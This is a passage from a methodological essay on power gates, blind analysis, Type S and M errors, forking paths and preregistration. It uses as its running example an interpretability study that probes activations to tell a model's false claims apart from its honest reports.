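| Positive control on other material | Safe | It tests the instrument on a different question |
| Results from shuffled labels | Safe if the code never runs the true labels | Shuffling breaks the link between label and activation |
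| AUROC of transcript length or wording alone | Leaks in part | Activations also encode length and wording |
| Total variance, or a plot without labels | Leaks when the groups differ widely | Two distant groups widen the overall spread |
| Group means | Leaks | Their difference is the effect |
| Plot coloured by label | Leaks | The separation is visible |
| Validation score of a probe | Leaks | This is the AUROC the gate is supposed to withhold |

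### How much the total variance reveals

If the team ignores the labels and computes one variance for all 212 projections, the result mixes the noise with the effect:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2 + p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

Here σ² is the variance within each group, δ is the difference between the group means, and p is the share of transcripts in the smaller group. The second term arises because the group means differ from the overall mean, the smaller group's by (1 − p)δ and the larger group's by pδ. Squaring these distances and averaging them, weighted by each group's share, gives p(1 − p)δ².

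The table shows how much this term adds to the variance, assuming normal scores with equal spread in both groups:

| Difference between means | AUROC | Increase with equal groups | Increase with 12 and 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.64 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.91σ | 0.74 | 21% | 4% |
| 2σ | 0.92 | 100% | 21% |
| 3σ | 0.98 | 225% | 48% |

The team could infer a separation from the total variance only if it knew σ² from another source. Even then, a variance estimated from 212 transcripts has a standard error of about 10%, so the team could detect an increase of 48% but not one of 4%.

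A plot can reveal more than a single variance can. Two normal groups of equal size and spread form two humps once their means are more than 2σ apart. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and researchers often plot the few directions in which they vary most. If the 12 false claims lie far from the rest in one of those directions, they may show up as a separate cloud even if the points aren't coloured by label.

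Using the total variance also distorts the gate. When two equal-sized groups have means 3σ apart, the total standard deviation is 80% larger than the within-group standard deviation σ, and the MDE for a difference in means increases by the same factor. So the larger the effect, the harder the gate is to pass. The team can avoid this by having a script subtract each group's mean and print only the remaining standard deviation. It could also estimate the standard deviation from the honest reports alone, if it assumes that false claims vary about as much.

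Shuffled labels can also reveal a little about the effect, because the spread of shuffled mean differences depends on the total variance, which a very large effect increases. For the AUROC of a fixed direction, the spread depends only on the two class counts, so it reveals nothing about the effect.

### Blind analysis in particle physics

Particle physicists often hide a result from themselves until they have fixed the procedure that will produce it. In a search for a rare decay, they hide all events in the range of energies or masses where the decay would appear. They choose their selection rules using simulations and the events on either side of that range, and look at the hidden events only after that. For a precision measurement, they may have the software add a secret constant to the answer. Analysts can then compare methods and look for errors without knowing whether the true answer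 agrees with theory.

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, which measured the magnetism of a heavy relative of the electron, used an equipment setting to hide the result from its analysts. Two physicists outside the collaboration set the frequency of a clock used in the measurement and kept the exact value to themselves. The analysts had all the data but couldn't calculate the final number until they received that frequency.

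Blind analysis guards against the common habit of adjusting selection rules and looking for bugs until a number looks right. The team that tries three analyses and reports the one with an AUROC of 0.77 has done the same thing.

The physicists' method only partly carries over to a researcher who has every activation on one disk. Physicists usually know where the signal would appear, so they can hide that region and study the rest. An exploratory interpretability researcher doesn't know which layer or direction matters, so they have to hide the labels instead. A large collaboration can also have someone else hold the hidden information. A researcher working alone with both the activations and the labels can compute the AUROC in one line of code, and couldn't later prove that they hadn't.

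Blind analysis keeps the results from influencing the choice of method, but a team that wants to stop an underpowered analysis needs a separate rule. Physicists calculate the expected sensitivity of a search in advance, but they generally look at the hidden data even when the sensitivity is low, and report an upper limit if they find nothing.

The transcript team could get most of the protection by splitting the work between two people. One person labels the transcripts, gives the activation files random names and keeps the key. The other calculates the gate and never reads the transcripts, since a false claim is easy to recognise in the text. A researcher working alone can write a script that loads the labels only after a file with the verdict exists, which prevents accidental peeking but not deliberate peeking.

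### Blinded re-estimation of sample size

The sample size of a clinical trial depends on a variance that the statisticians often have to guess. Partway through, they can check the guess without learning who received which treatment. They compute the total variance s² of the outcomes so far and recalculate the number of patients per arm:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\left(s^2-\delta_*^2/4\right)}{\delta_*^2}$$

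Here δ* is the difference the trial is designed to detect. Subtracting δ*²/4 removes the mixture term for two arms of equal size, assuming the true difference equals δ*.

Suppose the statisticians assumed a standard deviation of 10 and want to detect a difference of 5 with 80% power. They need 63 patients per arm. The blinded check then finds a total standard deviation of 12. After they subtract the variance that a difference of 5 between the arms would add, the number rises to 87. If the treatment does nothing, they should not have subtracted anything, and the right number is 91. The assumption about the effect therefore makes little difference here.

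Estimating the noise during a trial, without comparing the arms, guards against a bad initial guess while keeping the treatment effect hidden. A decision based on this estimate barely changes the false-positive rate because it doesn't use the difference between the arms. The trial therefore doesn't need the stricter significance thresholds that repeated looks at the effect would require.

The transcript team can separate noise from effect as trials do, but its archive is fixed. In a trial, an independent party holds the treatment codes, whereas the team can tell a transcript's group by reading it. Trials also often look for differences of 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, where the mixture term adds only 1 to 6% to the variance. Probes sometimes separate groups by 3 standard deviations, and at that distance a team that looks at the total variance is no longer blind to the effect.

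### How AI studies enforce the order

Several 2026 preprints follow this order by design. Most study what models or their users can observe from outside, and only one of those below edits internal states.

Separate data are the simplest safeguard. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, plan audits that test whether a model saw benchmark questions during training. They divide their material into three parts. On the first they train a score that distinguishes seen from unseen questions. On the second, where they know which questions the model saw, they measure the score's efficacy e, the difference in mean score between seen and unseen questions divided by the standard deviation among unseen ones. They then freeze the score and estimate how many questions the audit needs:

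$$m \approx \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{f\,e}\right)^2$$

Here f is the smallest fraction of seen questions the audit should detect. With an efficacy of 0.5, detecting a fraction of 10% at 80% power and a one-sided 5% significance level takes about 2,500 questions. They open the third part, the audit itself, only after this calculation. The second part is a positive control, so they can look at its effect freely.

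The efficacy mostly carried over to new data, but even with the separation, the sample sizes the formula calculated from it were wrong in all nine settings that had passed the validity checks. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which was inaccurate at the small sample sizes it produced. A planner that simulated the actual test gave safer sample sizes.

In a stricter design, researchers create the test data only after the plan is final. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, propose to measure how the language of a question, and of a model's visible reasoning, affects accuracy and cost. Their protocol includes a true power gate. They will use the smallest number of questions for which simulation shows at least 90% power for every main test and headline claim. The smallest effects of interest are 2 percentage points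 in accuracy and 10% in cost. They will estimate variances and correlations from a pilot on separate questions, but may not use the pilot to choose languages, models or hypotheses.

If no sample size within their resource limit passes, Zhu and Wang will keep data collection on hold and leave the threshold unchanged. This could well happen. They initially planned 240 questions for the main part, or 47,520 model runs, but a trial calculation on artificial assumptions suggested 2,352 questions, or about 466,000 runs. They don't treat this figure as final because they have no pilot data yet. They report no results, so nobody knows whether they will keep to the hold rule after an expensive failure.

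Experiments that edit a model's activations have an advantage because the effect doesn't exist until somebody runs the edited model. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this to screen their edits. They study why some rewrites of a multiple-choice question turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and test explanations by changing the model's internal state and recording the new answer.

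Their models compute in bfloat16, a compact number format in which neighbouring values near 100 are 0.5 apart, so rounding can erase a small edit or change its direction. Before reading any edited output, they use the unedited states and the planned edit to calculate whether the rounded edit stays within fixed tolerances. For the experiments that swap directions, the edit and its four random controls must all pass, and the rules forbid enlarging an edit or loosening the tolerances afterwards.

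One planned experiment was meant to compare two ways of changing the size of an internal difference on ReClor, a set of reading questions that require logical reasoning. No group of edits passed the gate, so the researchers ran none of them and reported the comparison as unavailable, not as zero. In a separate calibration experiment, 65 of 601 groups passed, and the researchers warn that these can't represent all 601.

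This gate tests numerical precision rather than power. A ReClor experiment on the direction of the difference passed it, but the experiment's main comparison had only seven questions. Hu and colleagues also already knew which rewrites had made the model fail and had used this to pair failures with successes, though they had not yet seen the effect of the edits.

In another part of their study, they searched for rewrites likely to make the model fail. They scored 25,691 candidates from internal measurements and kept the model's answers hidden until they had frozen the archive. The model failed 20.0% of the time on the final selection, against 2.5% on candidates chosen as low-risk. They had also hoped to discover a new type of harmful rewrite, but they hadn't frozen a definition before seeing the answers and declined to construct one from the successful examples.

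Software can also block a run until earlier steps are complete. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a model a persona changes how it writes code. Before the main run, their scripts checked that the plan had no blanks, its file hashes matched the live files, the list of models matched the plan, and an external signature was at least 24 hours old. Another step used the variance measured within conditions to set the number of runs per condition.

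They added these checks after earlier attempts went wrong. In one, they signed the plan on the day they collected the data. In another, the run covered six models instead of two. A proposed test program generated token counts that matched the expected result, and the analysis script would have read them as real data. A written instruction to stop is easier to miss than a script that won't start, and in one interpretability project an experiment ran while a halt was in force.

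Even a hard block can be amended. Salomon and colleagues required tasks of moderate difficulty, but both models solved nearly all of them. Before the main run, the researchers signed an amendment that made correctness secondary, and continued. They disclosed the amendment, but the original difficulty requirement no longer stopped the study.

### What a hash or timestamp proves

A file hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. In practice, changing one character of the file produces a different string. A reader with the original hash can check that the plan in the paper is the one the authors hashed. But the hash contains no date, and an author can change a private plan and compute a new hash at any time.

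Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, takes a commit's date from the author's own computer, and the author can rewrite the whole history before publishing it. A cryptographic signature shows that the holder of a key approved the contents, but it doesn't independently establish when. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that readers can't verify their signature from the released files alone.

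Private records still help honest researchers, because people forget what they planned. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that judges whether a robot has completed its task. They kept several protocols in local files that were dated or hash-locked, without an outside registry. One registered prediction about the judge's errors failed its criterion across eight settings. Removing one setting would have reversed the unfavourable comparison, but they left the verdict as a failure. Readers have to take the dates on trust, but they can see that the researchers applied a rule that went against their own prediction.

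A public timestamp comes from a third party. A preregistration site can store the plan itself, and a timestamping service can record just its hash, which keeps the plan private until publication. Either one proves that the plan existed by the recorded time. If the file is very short, such as the word "fail", the team should add random text before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could guess the contents and check the guess against the hash.

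A public timestamp doesn't prove that researchers didn't know the effect in advance. They might have had the activations for months and run the probe the day before, or timestamped several plans and published the convenient one. Guan and colleagues registered a test of cubes held just above or just below the rim of a tray, after exploratory work had pointed to that region. The judge wrongly accepted 148 of the 160 cubes below the rim and none of the 160 above it. The date on their registration, if correct, shows that the protocol preceded these 320 cases, but not that they had no idea what to expect, and they don't claim it does.

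Zhu and Wang's protocol makes the test questions depend on a number that nobody knows when the plan is written. The plan names a future release from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at set times. After an outside party has timestamped the plan, that number seeds the program that generates the questions. Zhu and Wang could rehearse on questions from another seed, but they couldn't have seen results on the actual test questions before the plan was timestamped.

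A team that is still collecting transcripts could choose its coding tasks in the same way. If the transcripts are already on disk, no timestamp can prove that nobody has looked at the data. In that case, the team can only publish its plan before running the comparison and list who has had access to both the labels and the activations, and what those people have already run.

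## Why does stopping before the effect is seen protect the interpretation?

When power is low, any result can mislead, so stopping before computing the effect protects researchers from misreading it. A significant estimate overstates the effect and occasionally has the wrong sign, and researchers easily mistake a non-significant one for evidence of no effect. Once they know the estimate, they can also find an analysis and an explanation that suit it. Calculating power from the observed effect doesn't help, because it only restates the result.

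### Errors of magnitude and sign

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two errors that become common when power is low. A sign error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. A magnitude error is an overstated effect, which they measure by the exaggeration ratio: the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. To calculate these, researchers assume a true effect D and work out what would happen if they repeated a study with standard error s many times. The power is

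$$\text{Power} = \left[1-\Phi\left(1.96 - \frac{D}{s}\right)\right] + \Phi\left(-1.96 - \frac{D}{s}\right)$$

If D is positive, the part in square brackets is the chance of a significant estimate in the right direction, and the last term is the chance of one in the wrong direction. Dividing the last term by the power gives the share of significant estimates with the wrong sign. To calculate the exaggeration ratio, Gelman and Carlin simulate many estimates, keep the significant ones, average their absolute values and divide that average by D.

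Suppose the 12 false claims really do differ from the 200 honest reports, by 0.3 standard deviations along a direction the team fixed in advance. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.58. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The standard error for these group sizes is 0.297, so D/s is 1.01.
2. The chance of a significant estimate in the right direction is 1 − Φ(0.95), or 17.1%.
3. The chance of one in the wrong direction is Φ(−2.97), or 0.15%.
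4. The power is therefore about 17%, and 0.9% of significant estimates have the wrong sign.
5. An estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 0.297 = 0.58, almost twice the true difference.
6. The significant estimates average 0.74, or 2.5 times the true difference.

An accurate estimate can't be significant in this design. A difference of 0.74 standard deviations also corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70, the smallest value the team considered worth following up. So when a separation too small to interest the team is significant, it would typically look just large enough to pursue.

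The errors depend heavily on the true difference:

| True difference (standard deviations) | True AUROC | Power | Significant estimates with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 6% | 17% | 7.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 17% | 0.9% | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 39% | under 0.1% | 1.6 |
| 0.74 | 0.70 | 70% | under 0.1% | 1.2 |

The last row shows that the team's gate failed fairly narrowly. If the true AUROC were 0.70, a significant estimate would overstate the difference by only about 20%. The errors become serious when the true separation is smaller than the team hoped, which the team can't know in advance.

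These ratios aren't specific to activations. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) explains that exaggeration depends only on the size of the true effect relative to the standard error, and gives a ratio of about 2.9 at 13% power. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) shows that below 50% power every significant estimate overstates the effect, while sign errors become negligible above about 30% power. Exaggeration is therefore a bigger worry for the transcript team than sign errors. Sign errors matter more when researchers compare two similar things, such as two text classifiers, where a sign error means declaring the worse model better. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that these errors are more likely in classifier comparisons with smaller test sets and smaller differences in accuracy.

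Correcting for a search over layers limits false positives, but it makes the exaggeration of real effects worse. If the team tests 32 layers with a Bonferroni correction, an estimate must reach 0.94 standard deviations to be significant. A true difference of 0.3 standard deviations at one layer then has less than a 2% chance of being detected there. The significant estimates average about 3.5 times the true difference, and an estimate of that size corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77.

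An inflated estimate also makes the follow-up study too small. If the team takes 0.74 as the true difference, it will calculate that a replication with 80% power needs 29 fresh transcripts per group. Detecting the real difference of 0.3 with the same power would take 175 per group. With only 29, the replication has about 21% power, so it will probably fail, and the team may conclude that a small but real effect does not exist.

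Some researchers doubt that these error calculations are useful. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by the psychologist Daniël Lakens and colleagues, argues for instead testing against the smallest effect that matters and reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that can be significant. The transcript team's critical effect size is 0.58, and calculating it requires no guess about the true difference. This helps with a new measurement inside a model, because Gelman and Carlin want the assumed effect to come from outside the data, and there may be no earlier literature on that measurement.

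*Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* (Lakens, 2025) includes a reply from Gelman, who explained that Type S and M error calculations were meant to show what happens when researchers select results for significance. He rarely selects results this way in his own work, so he rarely needs the calculations there, but he still recommends some form of design analysis before almost any study. Both sides agree that selecting significant results from noisy studies inflates the estimates. The case for a gate needs only that point, which applies to any team that chooses which layer to patch next by looking for a significant separation.

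### When a missed effect looks like no effect

If the true difference were 0.3 standard deviations, the transcript team would get a non-significant result 83% of the time. If its estimate were 0.1, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.48 to 0.68, equivalent to an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.68. That interval includes both zero and a difference more than twice the true one, so the result couldn't show that the groups are alike.

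Researchers who want to claim that an effect is absent or negligible need a different test. *Beyond “non-significant” results* (2026) recommends equivalence testing, in which researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter and check whether the data rule out anything that large. In the usual version, they conclude the effect is negligible only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that distance of zero.

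The transcript team could sometimes pass such a test. With a margin of 0.74 standard deviations, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.70, its estimate would have to fall within 0.25 standard deviations of zero. If the groups don't differ at all, the team would pass about 60% of the time with this margin, but only about 5% of the time with a margin equivalent to an AUROC of 0.64. So with 12 false claims, the team can sometimes rule out a large separation but almost never a moderate one, and it can't rule out either from a non-significant p-value alone.

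### Forking paths and hindsight

Gelman and Loken explain how a researcher who runs a single test can still have a multiple-comparisons problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four procedures:

- The researcher has only one possible test and runs it.
- The researcher chooses one of several possible tests before seeing the data.
- The researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.
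- The researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

People usually call the last of these fishing. Gelman and Loken think conditional choice is more common, and that researchers accused of it often think they are being accused of fishing. They truthfully answer that they ran one test and had a hypothesis beforehand. But a p-value describes how often a procedure would give such a result if there were no effect, so it has to account for what the researcher would have done with other data.

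Two psychology studies, published in the same journal in the same year, show how natural these choices can seem. Both compared women at different points in the menstrual cycle. One defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14, compared it with all other days, and reported an overall effect on the colour of women's clothes. The other used days 7 to 14, compared them with days 17 to 25, dropped the rest, and reported opposite effects on the politics of single and married women. Neither team had registered its choices. Gelman and Loken don't accuse either team of trying several analyses, but they argue that each broad theory would have fitted many other patterns equally well.

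The transcript team faces similar choices. If the groups separate in the middle layers, it can explain that models represent abstract properties there, and if they separate in the last layers, it can explain that those are closest to the output. It can justify averaging over the whole transcript because the deception might build up gradually, or using only the final words because the model makes its claim there. A researcher who has seen a hint of separation in one of these places can choose it for a good reason without ever feeling that they made a choice.

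Freedom to choose the analysis does more harm when power is low. When real differences are large and measurements are precise, most sensible analyses agree, so it matters less which one the researcher picks. With 12 noisy examples, different analyses can give very different answers. Preregistering one analysis removes that choice but doesn't make 12 examples more informative, so a significant result would still be exaggerated. The gate deals with the shortage of data by stopping the study before the effect is computed.

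Knowing the result also changes how plausible an explanation seems. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who had learned that one outcome had occurred considered it more likely than people who hadn't, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Those who knew the outcome couldn't fully disregard it, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Knowing it also affected which facts in the account they considered relevant.

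Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, connect hindsight bias to postdiction, in which researchers form a hypothesis to explain results they have already seen. Presenting that hypothesis as a prediction hides how uncertain it is. In exploratory work, postdiction is often the purpose, and it does little harm if the pattern is real and the researchers label the idea as a guess. If the pattern is noise, hindsight bias makes the guess feel better supported than it is. Warning researchers about the bias may not remove it, so withholding the effect estimate is more reliable than asking them to ignore it.

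### Why a power check on the observed effect comes too late

A team might hope to compute the AUROC first and check the power afterwards. If it calculates power from the effect it observed, the check adds no information. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, prove this for a simple one-sided test. Let z be the observed test statistic, meaning the estimate divided by its standard error, and let z_α be the value it must exceed to be significant. Then

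$$p = 1-\Phi(z), \qquad \text{observed power} = 1-\Phi(z_\alpha - z)$$

The p-value and the observed power both depend on the data only through z, so the p-value determines the observed power. When p equals the significance level, z equals z_α and the observed power is 50%. A non-significant result in this test therefore always has observed power below 50%, so observed power can never show that the test had high power and still found nothing.

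In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.20 corresponds to an observed power of 25%, 0.05 to 50%, 0.01 to 73% and 0.005 to 80%. Requiring 80% observed power is therefore the same as requiring a p-value below about 0.005. In the transcript study, an estimate would have to reach 0.83 standard deviations to pass. If the true difference is 0.3, every passing estimate is at least 2.8 times the true value. The check would let through only the most exaggerated results, which a gate is meant to keep out. Gelman and Carlin describe the same problem in small studies, where any significant estimate is large and a power calculation based on it makes the study look adequate.

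Using observed power can also lead people to interpret the evidence backwards. Suppose two studies both give non-significant results, and the first has higher observed power. Higher observed power means a smaller p-value, so the first study gives more evidence that an effect exists. People who use observed power would instead say that the first study more strongly supports the absence of an effect, on the grounds that it had a better chance of finding one.

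*The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (Replication Index, 2016) agrees that observed power is often uninformative for a single test, but objects that researchers cite Hoenig and Heisey's proof too broadly. A later Replication Index post adds that many statistics are transformations of one another, so observed power isn't flawed just because it is a transformation of the p-value. That is fair, but a transformation of the p-value still can't serve as a gate, because a gate has to assess the data independently of the result.

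A minimum detectable effect (MDE) calculated only from the group sizes is the same before and after the team runs the probe. For groups of 12 and 200, it is an AUROC of about 0.74. But once the team has seen the result, it can leave the calculation out if the AUROC was 0.77, or use low power as an excuse if it was 0.52. Gelman and Carlin note that researchers often seem to use power calculations made after seeing the results as an alibi for non-significant findings.

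The MDE also becomes less useful once an estimate exists. In one of Hoenig and Heisey's examples, the estimated mean is 2, with a standard error of 1.03, and just misses significance. The 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so it includes a true mean of 4 even though the design had about 97% power to detect one. After the result is known, the interval describes what the data support, and readers should no longer treat the MDE as an upper limit on the true effect.

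### Thousands of defensible circuits

Interpretability researchers have an unusually large number of analysis choices. They can easily rerun an analysis on stored activations, and they have few agreed defaults. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured how much these choices matter for circuits. It used gpt2-small and a standard task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary".

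Mahale varied seven choices: the method for scoring connections, what replaces a removed signal, how to corrupt the prompts, the metric for judging a circuit, the size threshold, the prompt format and the random seed. He took every option from a published implementation. He preregistered 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven scoring methods crashed in every run, which left 15,840. In 52% of these, no circuit passed the size rule, so only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit.

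The average overlap between two circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.14, and the median pair shared 4% of its edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* resampled the prompts, kept the method fixed, and found an average overlap of 0.56. The two studies covered different sets of models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing the method can matter more than changing the data.

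Mahale then used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement about which part of the model produces the behaviour and how widely the computation is spread. In 73% of pairs, the two statements differed. In the most common statement, the behaviour came from a large circuit concentrated in the early layers, and in the next most common, it came from a small circuit in the late layers. Either would be a reasonable finding in a paper, and a researcher who had only one would have no reason to suspect the other.

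Some of this disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Circuits also agreed more often than random ones of the same size, so they carry some information. One of the four metrics supplied about half of the surviving set. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on a second model but hasn't run it.

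A power gate would not have prevented this disagreement. The random seed decided which prompts each run used, and holding it constant lowered the disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points. Even with plenty of data for every circuit, analysts who made different choices would still have reached different conclusions. Mahale's results show how many interpretations are available to an interpretability researcher, but they don't show that small samples caused the disagreement.

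### Sentiment in an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "active" regions because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) produced a similar result in a neural network. They replaced the trained weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones, so the model had no learned knowledge of language. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence.

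Several of the main directions of variation in these activations correlated with whether a review was positive or negative (p < 0.05). A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on. A researcher who had run the same probe on a trained model might have reported that the model represents sentiment.

The probe's success doesn't have to be a statistical accident. Even random weights turn different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn to separate sentences containing "wonderful" from sentences containing "awful", although the network has never learned what either word means. The score would then reflect information in the text, and it would be a mistake to credit the network with a concept of sentiment.

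This study would probably pass a power gate. If half of the 300 sentences were positive, a test of a fixed direction could detect an AUROC of about 0.59, well below the 0.70 that the transcript team required. More sentences would only make the misleading result more certain. Méloux and colleagues attribute such results mainly to non-identifiability. The same measurements fit several incompatible explanations, and no amount of data can distinguish them unless researchers ask a more precise question. As a first remedy, they suggest running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and testing whether the trained one gives a stronger result. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

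### Errors that a gate leaves in place

A gate stops researchers from interpreting an effect estimate when their data are too limited to make it informative. It works best against exaggerated estimates, unsupported claims that there is no effect, and explanations of noise, so the team still needs other safeguards against different errors.

Confounding is one of these errors. If false claims tend to come from longer transcripts, collecting 200 false claims instead of 12 would get the study through its gate, but the probe might only be detecting length. A badly chosen instrument causes a similar problem, which the team can check for with a positive control and a randomised network.

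False positives also remain when power is high. Suppose a group studies 100 questions, of which only 10 involve a real effect, and tests each at the 5% level. With 80% power, it detects 8 of the real effects and gets 4.5 false positives on average, so 36% of its significant findings are false. With 17% power, it detects only 1.7 real effects on average, and the share of false findings rises to 73%. Both figures assume exactly one planned test per question. If the group tried several layers for each question without correcting for multiple tests, the share would be higher.

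A passed gate doesn't rule out exaggeration either, because it guarantees power only for effects at least as large as the threshold. Gelman and Carlin warn that the true effect may be smaller than the smallest effect researchers care about. With 18 false claims, the transcript team would pass its gate for an AUROC of 0.70. If the true difference were still 0.3 standard deviations, the power would be 23%, and significant estimates would average about 2.1 times the true difference. The team should therefore expect a separation that barely reaches significance to shrink on fresh transcripts.

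## Would it be better to compute the effect and report the uncertainty?

The team could skip the power gate, compute the separation between its 12 false claims and 200 honest reports, and publish it with a wide interval for readers to judge. Epidemiologists, physiologists and language researchers have argued over similar choices for years. Most were debating preregistration or power requirements for existing data, but several of their objections also apply to gates.

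### What 12 false claims add to a prior

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the team believes about the true difference before seeing the data. The team can update the prior with the data whatever the design's power, so a Bayesian sees no reason to reject an estimate just because it is imprecise.

Suppose the team expects 19 out of 20 comparisons like this one to have modest true differences, scattered around zero with a standard deviation τ of 0.5. It expects one in 20 to be a surprise, drawn from a much wider distribution with τ = 3. The unit is the standard deviation within a group, along a direction the team fixed in advance. For either kind of comparison, an estimate d̂ with standard error s turns the prior into a normal distribution with

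$$\text{mean} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,\hat d, \qquad \text{SD} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\tau^2+1/s^2}}$$

The team then reweights the two kinds by how well each predicted the estimate. With 12 and 200 transcripts, s is 0.297. If the true difference is 0.3, the team will typically see an estimate near 0.3, and if it is 3, an estimate near 3:

| | Before the data | Estimate of 0.3 | Estimate of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
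| Mean belief about the difference | 0 | 0.22 | 2.97 |
| 95% interval | −1.2 to 1.2 | −0.28 to 0.73 | 2.39 to 3.55 |
| The same interval as an AUROC | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.42 to 0.70 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Probability that the difference is positive | 50% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| Probability that the AUROC is at least 0.70 | 9% | 2% | over 99.9% |

The very large effect settles the question, even with only 12 cases. The small one leaves the direction uncertain, but the team still learns that a separation worth following up is unlikely. That might be a good reason to move on to another question, and the team wouldn't have learned it by stopping at a failed gate.

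The result depends on the prior, though. Suppose the true difference is 0.3 but the team estimates 0.74, the average of the significant estimates for an effect of that size. With the prior above, its mean belief becomes 0.55, still 1.8 times the truth. A more sceptical team that expected differences of around 0.2 would reach 0.23, close to the truth, but its standard deviation would only fall from 0.20 to 0.17. If a prior matches the real mix of effects, the updated beliefs are right on average, even for comparisons picked because they looked large. Nobody knows that mix yet for a new measurement inside a model.

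Bayesian critics are right that underpowered data contain information. But the team can use that information safely only if it writes down its prior before seeing the estimate and reports the whole posterior distribution afterwards. If the team chooses its prior later, the result can influence that choice.

### Estimating now and pooling later

In *Causal analyses of existing databases*, the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán (2021) objects to rules that deny researchers access to medical records when their analysis would have low power. He argues that an effect is a quantity to estimate, not a signal that a study either detects or misses. Several imprecise studies of an important question are better than none, because someone can combine them later.

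Power calculations support his argument. If eight teams each compared 12 false claims with 200 honest reports, and the true difference were 0.3 in every model, their pooled estimate would have 80% power. If the true difference varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 12 teams would be needed. Each of these teams would have failed its own gate, and if none of them had computed the effect, there would be no estimates to pool.

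But pooling works only if teams report their estimates whatever the result. If they publish only significant results, the average stays near 0.74, and adding studies just narrows the interval around that wrong value. Campbell, de Jong and colleagues make this their main point in replying to Hernán in *A few things to consider when deciding whether or not to conduct underpowered research*. They don't dispute the principle, but they say small observational studies damage trust in science mainly because researchers report them selectively.

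Gelman takes a position between the two in a blog post, *There are no underpowered datasets; there are only underpowered analyses* (2023). He thinks a small study is fine if the researchers will report the raw data and summarise them without selection. He thinks it is a bad idea if they expect to sort the results by statistical significance or any similar threshold, including whether an interval excludes zero.

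Promises to report everything are hard to keep. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz) cites a finding that in about half of preregistered psychology experiments, researchers did not report all the hypotheses they had registered. An interpretability team that intends to publish every interval can compute dozens in an afternoon, so it has even more opportunities to leave some out.

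Interpretability teams also need to agree on what they are measuring before they can pool their results. Two hospitals can both count heart attacks, but a direction in one model's activations has no counterpart with the same coordinates in another model. The teams would need to use the same rule for choosing the layer and direction, the same definition of a false claim and the same scale. Otherwise, each team would be estimating a different quantity.

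A team that stops before computing the effect can still publish its labelled transcripts and, where the model's licence allows, the activations. Anyone who later assembles a larger collection can then apply one analysis to all of it, which is better than averaging estimates from different analyses. Patient records are much harder to share this way. The chance to estimate the effect is lost only if the team deletes the files or publishes nothing, so a team that stops should deposit its data, particularly if the model may be withdrawn.

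### Computing an estimate and keeping it sealed

Some medical database researchers keep their estimates hidden until the study has passed a set of checks. Conover, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Objective study validity diagnostics*, recommend either interpreting the checks before anyone sees the results or revealing only the results that pass limits set in advance. One of the checks is a minimum detectable relative risk (MDRR), which for two treatment groups is

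$$\text{MDRR} = \exp\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta}}{\sqrt{E\,p_A\,p_B}}\right)$$

Here E is the number of patients who had the outcome, and p_A and p_B are the shares of patients in each group. An MDRR of 2 means that the study can reliably detect a doubling of the risk. Conover and colleagues suggest requiring an MDRR below 10. With two equal groups, six patients with the outcome are enough to meet that limit, whereas an MDRR below 2 requires 66, so their limit stops only the most underpowered studies. They quote Hernán's objection and reply that people struggle to interpret the wide intervals from grossly underpowered studies.

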